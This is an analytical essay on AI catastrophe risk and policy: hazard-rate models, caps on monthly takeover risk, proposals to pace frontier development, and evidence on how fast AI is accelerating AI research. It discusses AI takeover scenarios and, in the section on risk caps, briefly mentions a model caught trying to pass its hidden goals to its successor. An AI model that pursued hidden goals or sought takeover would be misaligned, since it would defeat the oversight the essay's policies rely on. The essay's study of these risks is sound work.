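Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties the risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. A society that consumed less would not necessarily be safer from engineered viruses or misaligned AI.

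Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism because its hazard rate eventually falls even though technology itself raises it. This reply works only if β is greater than α, meaning a society can reduce the danger by keeping consumption constant and spending all its gains from new technology on safety. Suppose technology doubles while consumption stays the same, so that x halves. If α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard rate halves. If α is 3 instead, the hazard rate doubles despite the extra safety spending, and only falling consumption could reduce it.

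The dispute is therefore now about technology, and wealth alone cannot settle it. Nobody has measured α or β for AI. The productivity of safety research is also unknown, as Gan points out, and it helps determine whether money can buy enough protection.

Rivalry is another difficulty. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology at any level of consumption. A rich country in an arms race may feel no more able to slow down than a poor one. An AI race might be the kind of severe and lasting policy failure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it would take to weaken or overturn their result.

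A reader of another forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, asks what happens if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. Stagnation might then be better than crossing the peak. For example, if crossing carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and stagnation a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, it would take nearly 14,000 years of stagnation to reach the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe, but in this case their argument would matter only to people who plan for tens of thousands of years. It would be only a weak objection to a ten-year pause to make the crossing safer.

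Researchers can also ask forecasters about the risk directly. Clancy uses median forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks. One question concerned a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The experts gave an 8 percent chance of this by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 1.5 and 4 percent. The table converts these answers into average hazard rates.

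| Period | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% a year | 0.36% a year |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% a year | 0.05% a year |

The experts' answers imply that the risk falls sharply after mid-century, while the superforecasters' answers imply that it hardly falls. Both groups had heard the same arguments, and their implied rates end up almost the same. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no expert expected exactly this path. A disaster that kills 1 percent of people is far short of extinction, and the question doesn't cover AI takeover. The forecasts show that some informed people expect a time of perils in biology, but they don't show what would end it.

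### Stating what turns the curve down

Risk peaks in the model only if policymakers respond rationally, and readers can easily lose sight of that assumption. 2PM's post on the revised paper concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The post mentions the assumption only in passing, and it recommends acceleration to business executives, whose risks the model doesn't describe.

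The caption of a risk curve should therefore state the assumption that makes the curve turn down. For the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, it could read, "The hazard rate falls after about 2049 because governments are assumed to start giving up consumption for safety then, and to give up more as they grow richer." If a curve falls because safety research succeeds, or because the danger ends at some level of capability, the caption should state that instead.

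A second line on the same chart could show the hazard rate if the assumption fails and nobody in the simulation ever gives up consumption for safety. The rate would keep growing 2 percent a year, from 0.1 percent now to about 0.7 percent a century from now, and the probability of catastrophe over that century would be about 27 percent. With the planner's response, the hazard rate never exceeds about 0.17 percent a year, so the probability over the same century is at most 16 percent.

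## What does a cap on monthly risk promise when the peak is unknown?

A cap on monthly risk limits how dangerous any single month may be. A government can set one without knowing when the risk will peak or trusting the assumptions that make a projected risk curve turn down. But we can't work out a limit on the total risk from the cap unless we also know how long the danger will last.

### A cap per month or a budget for the whole period

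Suppose a regulator caps the hazard rate at 0.01 a month and developers stay exactly at the cap. The probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent after one year and 45 percent after five. The regulator could instead set a budget of 0.12 for the cumulative hazard. That keeps the total probability at 11 percent however long the danger lasts, but a longer period lowers the average hazard allowed per month.

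| Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe at a cap of 0.01 a month | Average hazard rate per month under a total budget of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 0.010 |
| 2 years | 21% | 0.005 |
| 5 years | 45% | 0.002 |
| 10 years | 70% | 0.001 |

A developer could use the whole budget in one month, at twelve times the capped rate, and stay within the rules if the other months were safe. If the risk estimates are correct, the total risk is no worse than with a steady hazard. But if the true hazard is five times the estimate, that month carries a 45 percent chance of catastrophe before anyone can discover the mistake. Over a year at the lower rate, inspectors would have some time to notice warning signs.

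A budget can also run out before the risk has peaked. The regulator can then stop development, but existing models remain dangerous while they are in use, so the hazard rate doesn't drop to zero. The regulator will also be tempted to grant a second budget, because everyone has survived the risk already taken and the benefits of continuing look much as they did at the start.

A cap avoids both problems but may only spread the danger over a longer period. If the remaining steps to more capable AI carry a total hazard of 0.4 no matter how slowly developers take them, a cap of 0.01 a month spreads that hazard over at least 40 months without reducing it.

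### Four ways to slow development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four options for the United States alone.

| Option | Example | What auditors have to check |
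|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute goes into improving models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a given use of a model counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | About 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

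The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, the simplest option, and work towards the cap on risk, which it considers the best option if done well. In between, the government would choose either minimum compute shares or the nine-month lag. The pause is a stopgap, and companies could prepare for its end by generating training data in advance.

Under the minimum shares, companies have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Much research improves both safety and capability, and the publication rule spares auditors from deciding whether a project is really about safety. A company that used its safety compute to build stronger models would bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

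The lag would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. People who doubt this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to have few drawbacks.

### How 1 percent a month becomes 40 percent

The AI Futures Project gives an example of the cap that supposes AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A cap on risk might cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project writes that, with three leading companies, this means an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month. The footnote for this figure discusses how to define a takeover and contains no arithmetic.

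The figure can be reconstructed by adding up the hazard:

3 companies × 18 months × 0.01 = 0.54

This gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42 percent, which is close enough to 40 percent. But the dangerous period lasts 18 months only at full speed, and the cap is meant to slow development. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up after a US halt. If the cap adds that year, the period lasts 30 months. At the same monthly rate, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.9 and the probability of takeover to 59 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent over 30 months, each company's risk would have to average about 0.57 percent a month.

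The total risk also rises with the number of companies. A fourth company at 1 percent a month would raise the total over 18 months to 51 percent, even if all four obeyed the rule. The AI Futures Project also expects the early months to be safer than average, so it would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent, which further weakens the guarantee on total risk.

The AI Futures Project does not present 40 percent as an acceptable risk. It says one way to choose the target is to ask what the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 1 percent monthly risk, spread evenly over the month, is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour.

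### Where the extra months fall

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk to fixed compute shares, partly because most of the extra time from fixed shares comes at low levels of capability. It would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and safety research could get help from more capable AI systems.

Gan simulates a version of the minimum shares in which companies devote 7.7 percent of their compute to capability research instead of 50 percent. The whole period then lasts 30 months instead of 18. One can use Gan's formulas to calculate where in the period the extra year falls.

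| Part of the capability index | Full speed | With minimum shares | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 15.1 months | 26.2 months | 11.1 months |
| Upper half | 2.9 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months |

Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the upper half, but that half gets less than a tenth of the extra time because total compute keeps growing. At first, a company with a small research share needs many more months to make up for the missing compute. Later, the total stock is so much larger that even a small share is enough to move quickly.

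Late delay is only useful if safety research works. Gan also simulates the case in which the research achieves nothing, with each rule set so that it would use a full year of delay if research worked as assumed. In that case, the minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed. A lag on the models used for AI research raises it by 16.8 points because it keeps people exposed to the most dangerous models for longer. Gan has to set this lag at 21 months to use the full year of delay.

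A cap on risk also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than delay. For example, a company that catches a model trying to give its successor its own hidden goals can lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model. Withdrawing it would not count toward compliance with a rule about compute shares.

The AI Futures Project favours a cap on monthly risk but acknowledges its weaknesses. Assessors who look a month ahead may give companies little reason to fund safety research that pays off years later. If companies can't protect their models from theft or copying, slowing down early may be better because there is less to steal. Companies will press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares would be harder to misuse this way because they apply equally to everyone and leave less room for judgment. A badly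 run cap could also displace cruder rules that are harder to game.

### A ceiling and a deadline together

Any cap on risk is harder to keep when delay is also limited. In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Gan works out when a government can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a deadline, which requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the lead over China.

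In the model, companies divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. Capability research moves the index F from 0 to 1. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against all later models. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability rises. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for all companies together, or about 1.6 percent each if there are three companies.

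Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling.

How long that takes depends on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74, because part of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. At that maximum rate, halving the hazard once takes 2.9 months, and all the halvings take 17.2 months.

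The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the 17.2 months would become 30. Below that level, no policy can keep both promises. Even at 0.57, the promises would probably fail, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI.

### A policy that keeps both promises

Gan also finds a policy that works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. For the first year, companies put all their compute into safety research and capability doesn't change. They then follow the full-speed development path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. Because compute quadrupled during the first year, this takes an eighth of their compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety research.

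At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in Gan's main full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but they receive no services at all for the first 30 months. Gan nevertheless assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which seems optimistic because companies would have to buy all those chips without any customers.

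With better evidence about safety research, a government could keep the promises while giving up much less. If it could be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss of services would need only 7.5 months of learning and would give up 4.1 percent of services over five years. It would leave an 8 percent risk.

The 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent, the three companies and the year of lead all come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes judgments, not estimates. Gan derives the assumed productivity even less directly, by treating the policy that cuts the risk to 40 percent as if it were a year-long pause at the start. When Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the minimum productivity stays the same only because the ceiling becomes stricter in proportion.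 With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the ceiling would be about 0.34 percent per company per month.

### What the ceiling alone guarantees

The 8 percent depends on the whole policy, and the ceiling alone gives a much weaker guarantee. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than the 75 percent at full speed. Risk in the simulation is far lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

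The ceiling can also rule out a fairly safe policy. Suppose companies pause capability research at the start, spend the freed compute on safety for a year, and then resume with the usual 5 percent safety share. In Gan's main scenario, this cuts the total risk to 15 percent, but the policy violates the ceiling because the last models are still too dangerous for a short time. A government that instead capped total risk at, say, 20 percent would accept it.

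Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard to bound the total directly, but notes that it faces the same conflict with the deadline. A government could also tighten the ceiling to 0.017 a month for all companies together, which would guarantee a total risk of at most 40 percent over 30 months. In Gan's model, this raises the minimum productivity of safety research from 0.57 to 0.72 of the assumed level. The increase is modest for a ceiling almost three times as strict, because each halving of the ceiling requires only one more halving of the hazard.

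An unknown peak makes the hazard of the final model uncertain. Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each level of capability is and is uncertain only about how well safety research works. If the final model were ten times as dangerous as assumed, companies would need another 3.3 halvings, and the minimum productivity would rise to 0.90. So a regulator who can't estimate the danger of the most advanced models to within a factor of ten can't tell whether the two promises are compatible.

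A ceiling may also take effect too late to prompt the most useful work. In the scenario, the hazard at full speed first exceeds the ceiling after 13.1 months. Until then, a company can comply without doing anything extra, even though a month of pause for safety research is most valuable at the start. From month 15.9, a pause with the usual safety share increases total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little future hazard is left to reduce. Companies would have to prepare for the ceiling long before it affects them.

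If safety research is less productive than assumed, a cap on monthly risk leads to a longer delay. In Gan's simulation, staying under the cap takes 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed compute shares, less productive research exposes people to more risk but doesn't change the dates.

### Who gives up the compute

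In a companion preprint, Gan tries to minimise total risk directly instead of capping monthly risk. The regulator limits the loss of customer services to about 2.1 months of what customers would receive during the dangerous period. Gan tests a policy that moves compute to safety only from customers, and moves more of it early, when customers lose least and new knowledge protects against most of the remaining danger. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

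These gains are much smaller than in the first preprint, mainly because customers keep most of their services. If customers are the only ones who give up compute, capabilities also arrive on their original dates, which could make such a policy easier for a government worried about China to accept.

It is sometimes better to take compute from capability research than from customers. Doing so gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but it also delays better services. In the main scenario, the compute should come from customers alone if finishing the most capable AI would free enough compute to raise their services by more than 34 percent. If the increase would be smaller, it should also come from capability research. That answer can change with the company. Gan estimates from one leading developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses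 other than serving paying customers. When research has that much compute, taking some of it causes less delay, so research becomes the better source.

### Speed limits on the technology

A government could limit the speed of development instead of the hazard. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that can learn about a new technology by using it more widely or by waiting. Wider use can't be reversed and may do serious harm, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so the company tends to go too fast.

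Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a legal maximum on how far a company may expand the technology. At each date, the maximum is the level a regulator in full control would choose, given what it knows so far. Below the maximum, the company chooses freely and pays no tax. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how the company's interests differ from society's.

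In the proof, a company that is too eager has no selfish reason to stay below the limit. If it does so anyway, it must see enough value in waiting for more information, and its caution leaves society at least as well off as the regulator's own plan would have.

A cap on monthly risk needs no estimate of where the technology peaks, because the regulator can raise the cap as evidence arrives. It is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever happened in the meantime. This has been proved for technologies with a finite number of levels. By contrast, survivors may want to renew a fixed lifetime budget for risk.

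The "speed limit" is a maximum level for each date, so a company that has held back can catch up quickly. If the maximum is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, a company that did nothing for two years may jump straight to 3, unless the regulator lowers the limit because of what it learns on the way up. A cap on compute can lead to a similar jump if chips accumulate while the cap is in force.

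The guarantee also applies to society's expected gains, not the probability of a catastrophe, and even the best possible worst case may be bad. To set the limit, the regulator has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. For AI, these are much the same questions that assessors of monthly risk have to answer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also argues for slower capability improvement, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposes permanent external evaluators within each company, shared limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance, and then an attempt at global coordination (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

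Like every case for delay, Amodei's argument depends on safety research being productive. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, a year of research at the usual share would cut all later hazard by 64 percent, and two years would cut it by 87 percent. At half that productivity, the reductions would be 40 and 64 percent. Either level of productivity would bring a large gain, but nobody knows whether the true level is anywhere near this range.

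In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November sequel that proposes principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) says that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects comparing it to a roll of dice with fixed odds. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers more assertion than argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. On either view, if the hazard changes with every decision a company makes, a regulator's estimate from last month may already be out of date.

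### Who could measure monthly risk?

The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside organisations the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. The Project mentions METR, which has already assessed risks with the companies' voluntary cooperation, as a possible starting point. But METR's report contains no numerical estimate of risk, so it couldn't be used to enforce a cap of 1 percent.

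Assessors would first have to agree on when an AI takeover is complete. It might be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, when the government can no longer shut the company down, or when a billion people are dead. The earlier events are more useful for regulation, because a government may still be able to act. They are also more likely, so whether a company meets the cap could depend on the definition.

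Regulators can't settle who is right from experience. To show with 95 percent confidence that the hazard is below 1 percent per company per month, they would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe. With three companies, that takes more than eight years, and the models would have changed many times by then. Aviation regulators can compare their limits with test results and millions of flight hours, but the only direct evidence that an estimate of AI takeover risk is too low would be a catastrophe.

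The result would also depend on how the government combines the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. With equal weights the average is 1.9 percent, and the company has broken the rule. If the government gives the most pessimistic assessor a weight of only 10 percent and splits the rest equally, the average is 0.8 percent and the company may continue. If the true risk is three times what the assessors estimate, three companies each officially at 1 percent a month would together run an 80 percent risk over 18 months.

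Tim Fist, Saif Khan and five co-authors are more sceptical of pacing as a whole in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a piece for Noah Smith's blog. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a US policy institute. The group isn't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly, and doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies it yet. For now they recommend steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger never arrived, such as better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and a larger budget for the government's AI evaluation centre.

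If limits become necessary, Fist and colleagues would tie them to thresholds. Their illustrations include an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misaligned AI causing a set amount of harm. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government to consider moving resources from automated AI research to safety and to wider use of existing AI. Inspectors can check whether such an event has happened without agreeing on a probability. However, harm is a late signal, and a smaller incident of the kind the threshold describes might not come before a takeover.

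Even rules about compute, which seem easier to check, face practical obstacles. Fist and colleagues say that no technology for verifying how others use their AI chips is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. They warn that without such technology "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for rules within the United States, and only an international agreement would need much stronger technical checks. But better chip monitoring would solve only part of the problem for a cap on monthly risk, because auditors would still have to turn what they saw into a probability.

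## How do AI developers report where their curves may go?

Outside assessors can judge the risk of future AI systems only if they know how fast the systems are improving. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish much more about this, including extrapolated trends, target dates, statistics on their own research, and announcements that a model had or had not crossed a danger threshold. Neither company's main publication on the subject specifies a ceiling, a numerical probability, or a measurement that would show that progress had slowed.

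### Anthropic's extrapolation to 2027

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic starts from METR's time horizons, which it reads as doubling about every four months. Anthropic writes that if this continues, AI could handle tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks.

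This projection has a clearly stated assumption, but "weeks" is a broad category. The table starts from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and uses a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Time horizon reaches two weeks | Time horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | 16 weeks |
| 7 months | September 2027 | 3 weeks |
| 10 months | May 2028 | 1.5 weeks |

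If growth slowed to the older trend, a doubling every seven months, AI would still manage two-week tasks in 2027. Anthropic's statement would be wrong only if the doubling time rose above about eight months. A more specific projection, such as a four-week horizon by May 2027, would reveal a slowdown much sooner, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure it.

Anthropic also writes that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and that the curve has not yet bent. Its own examples leave some doubt about this. It gives time horizons of about four minutes for a model from March 2024, an hour and a half for one from a year later, and 12 hours for one from a year after that. The time horizon therefore grew 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. But this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a small error in the middle value would change both factors substantially.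 If that value were one hour, they would be 15 and 12.

At least one of the other curves has to flatten, because models already have near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a test of real-world software engineering.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend turns out to be an S-curve, perhaps because good research judgment doesn't come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" and considers it unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction, and Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. It calls the third, full recursive self-improvement, plausible. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these likelihoods or say how far capabilities would rise before the S-curve levelled off.

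Whether the first future happens depends largely on research judgment, for which Anthropic has only early evidence. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20 percent. Claude is clearly improving at this test, but the 64 percent comes from moments selected because the researcher had chosen poorly.

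### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI has published target dates rather than a trend. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It reported "strong progress" towards the second, which it dates to March 2028.

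A target is different from a forecast, because a company might choose a date it has a 90 percent chance of meeting, to reassure investors, or one with a 30 percent chance, to motivate its staff. OpenAI gives no range around its March 2028 target and no probability of meeting it. Meeting the first goal on time is some evidence that its targets are realistic, although OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result.

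OpenAI also defines an intern loosely, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

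Descriptions of the automated researcher vary even more. Harvey describes an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision. So in March 2028, people could agree on what OpenAI's system can do and still disagree about whether the company had met its target.

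OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The ratio measures use rather than output, so it would rise if an agent took twice as long over the same task. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly hold back the rest, and a shortage of compute may also slow research.

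OpenAI's account of its safety restrictions shows how a slowdown in one series can mislead. On 7 August it restricted work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that total compute in use fell by only about 2 percent. A chart of Astra-class models alone would have shown a steep drop, though researchers had mostly moved their chips to other work.

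### A share that has to stop rising

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

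The result of extending such a series depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Suppose the share in February was exactly 1 percent. Six months after August, a straight line gives 51 percent, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 92 percent, and exponential growth gives an impossible 676 percent. The starting value is also uncertain, because "less than 1 percent" gives only an upper limit. If it was 0.1 percent, the share grew 260-fold instead of 26-fold, though the two starting values differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

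A share also cannot exceed 100 percent, and readers cannot infer the ceiling of AI capability from that limit. As the share approaches 100 percent, its curve will flatten even if Claude is improving faster than ever. The share of work at AL3 or above is already over 90 percent.

Nor does the share show how much faster research is going. Anthropic mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

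1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With Claude leading 26 percent of the work, the work overall can't go more than 1.35 times as fast, even if the part Claude leads takes no time. But if AI doubles the speed of 90 percent of the work, the work overall goes 1.8 times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come from work in which Claude only assists, which the headline figure of 26 percent leaves out.

The share of tasks led by AI can rise even if people do as much work as before. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, none led by AI, and then uses AI to lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent. Something like this happens at Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

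Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings come from Anthropic's own AI models, which examined internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A new version of Claude might rate the same records differently, so Anthropic would have to re-rate old records with each new version to keep the series comparable.

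In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down, as its chief executive has proposed. A flatter curve could then result from a decision instead of a technical limit, so Anthropic would need to mark the date of any such agreement on the chart.

### Has research become twice as fast?

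Five days after introducing the index, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, states that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Anthropic also judged the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. These judgments matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates AI research.

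The two publications don't contradict each other. Amdahl's law shows that Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall speed. But the sentence in the system card rules out very little. It would still be true if research had become 1.9 times as fast, more than twice as fast but only for a short time, or more than twice as fast partly for reasons other than AI.

METR then examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from mid-August to late October. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto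 freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate as about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and says METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

These numbers are very close to the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6. The 80 percent figure is also very uncertain, so the evidence doesn't show whether AI has doubled the pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks, based on the report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

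The doubling is also relative to a baseline, the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been a quarter faster, the 1.9 becomes 1.5. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at other work. Employees' own estimates averaged a twelvefold gain in productivity. METR gave these little weight because people answered informal polls quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

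In an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that the public has not seen, some of which finished training as late as September and October. A chart of released models therefore stops short of the frontier, and outsiders will see a change of pace months after the company does.

METR came closest to addressing the upper end. It saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It added that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

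Readers can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the kind of information forecasters need to estimate a ceiling. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

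His argument is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for conclusions, such as a probability that progress will slow within two years, because a competitor could hardly use them as instructions.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often report thresholds instead of curves. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached that level.

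Suppose cyber capability were measured on a scale where the Critical level began at 100. If testers put a model between 60 and 110, they can't rule out that it has reached the Critical level. If better tests put the model between 105 and 150, they can declare that it has. "Cannot rule out" therefore means that the top of the plausible range is above the threshold. Readers can't tell from the phrase how far above it is, or whether the chance that the model has reached the Critical level is 5 percent or 60 percent.

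The 25 days between the two announcements don't measure growth either, because Astra might have improved during that time or OpenAI might have learned more about the same model. Once a model reaches the highest level, the scale can't show any further increase. A successor ten times as capable would also be "Critical", so the label, like a censored value, gives only a lower bound on capability.

The vague phrase is still useful for safety. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra based on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before it was sure. A developer that acts whenever it can't exclude the danger will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but waiting for proof means acting too late if its tests are slow.

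Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets warning levels below what it calls critical capability levels. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning level for cyberattacks, and Google said that a revision of the model in the next few months might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. This forecast gives a short time frame but no probability.

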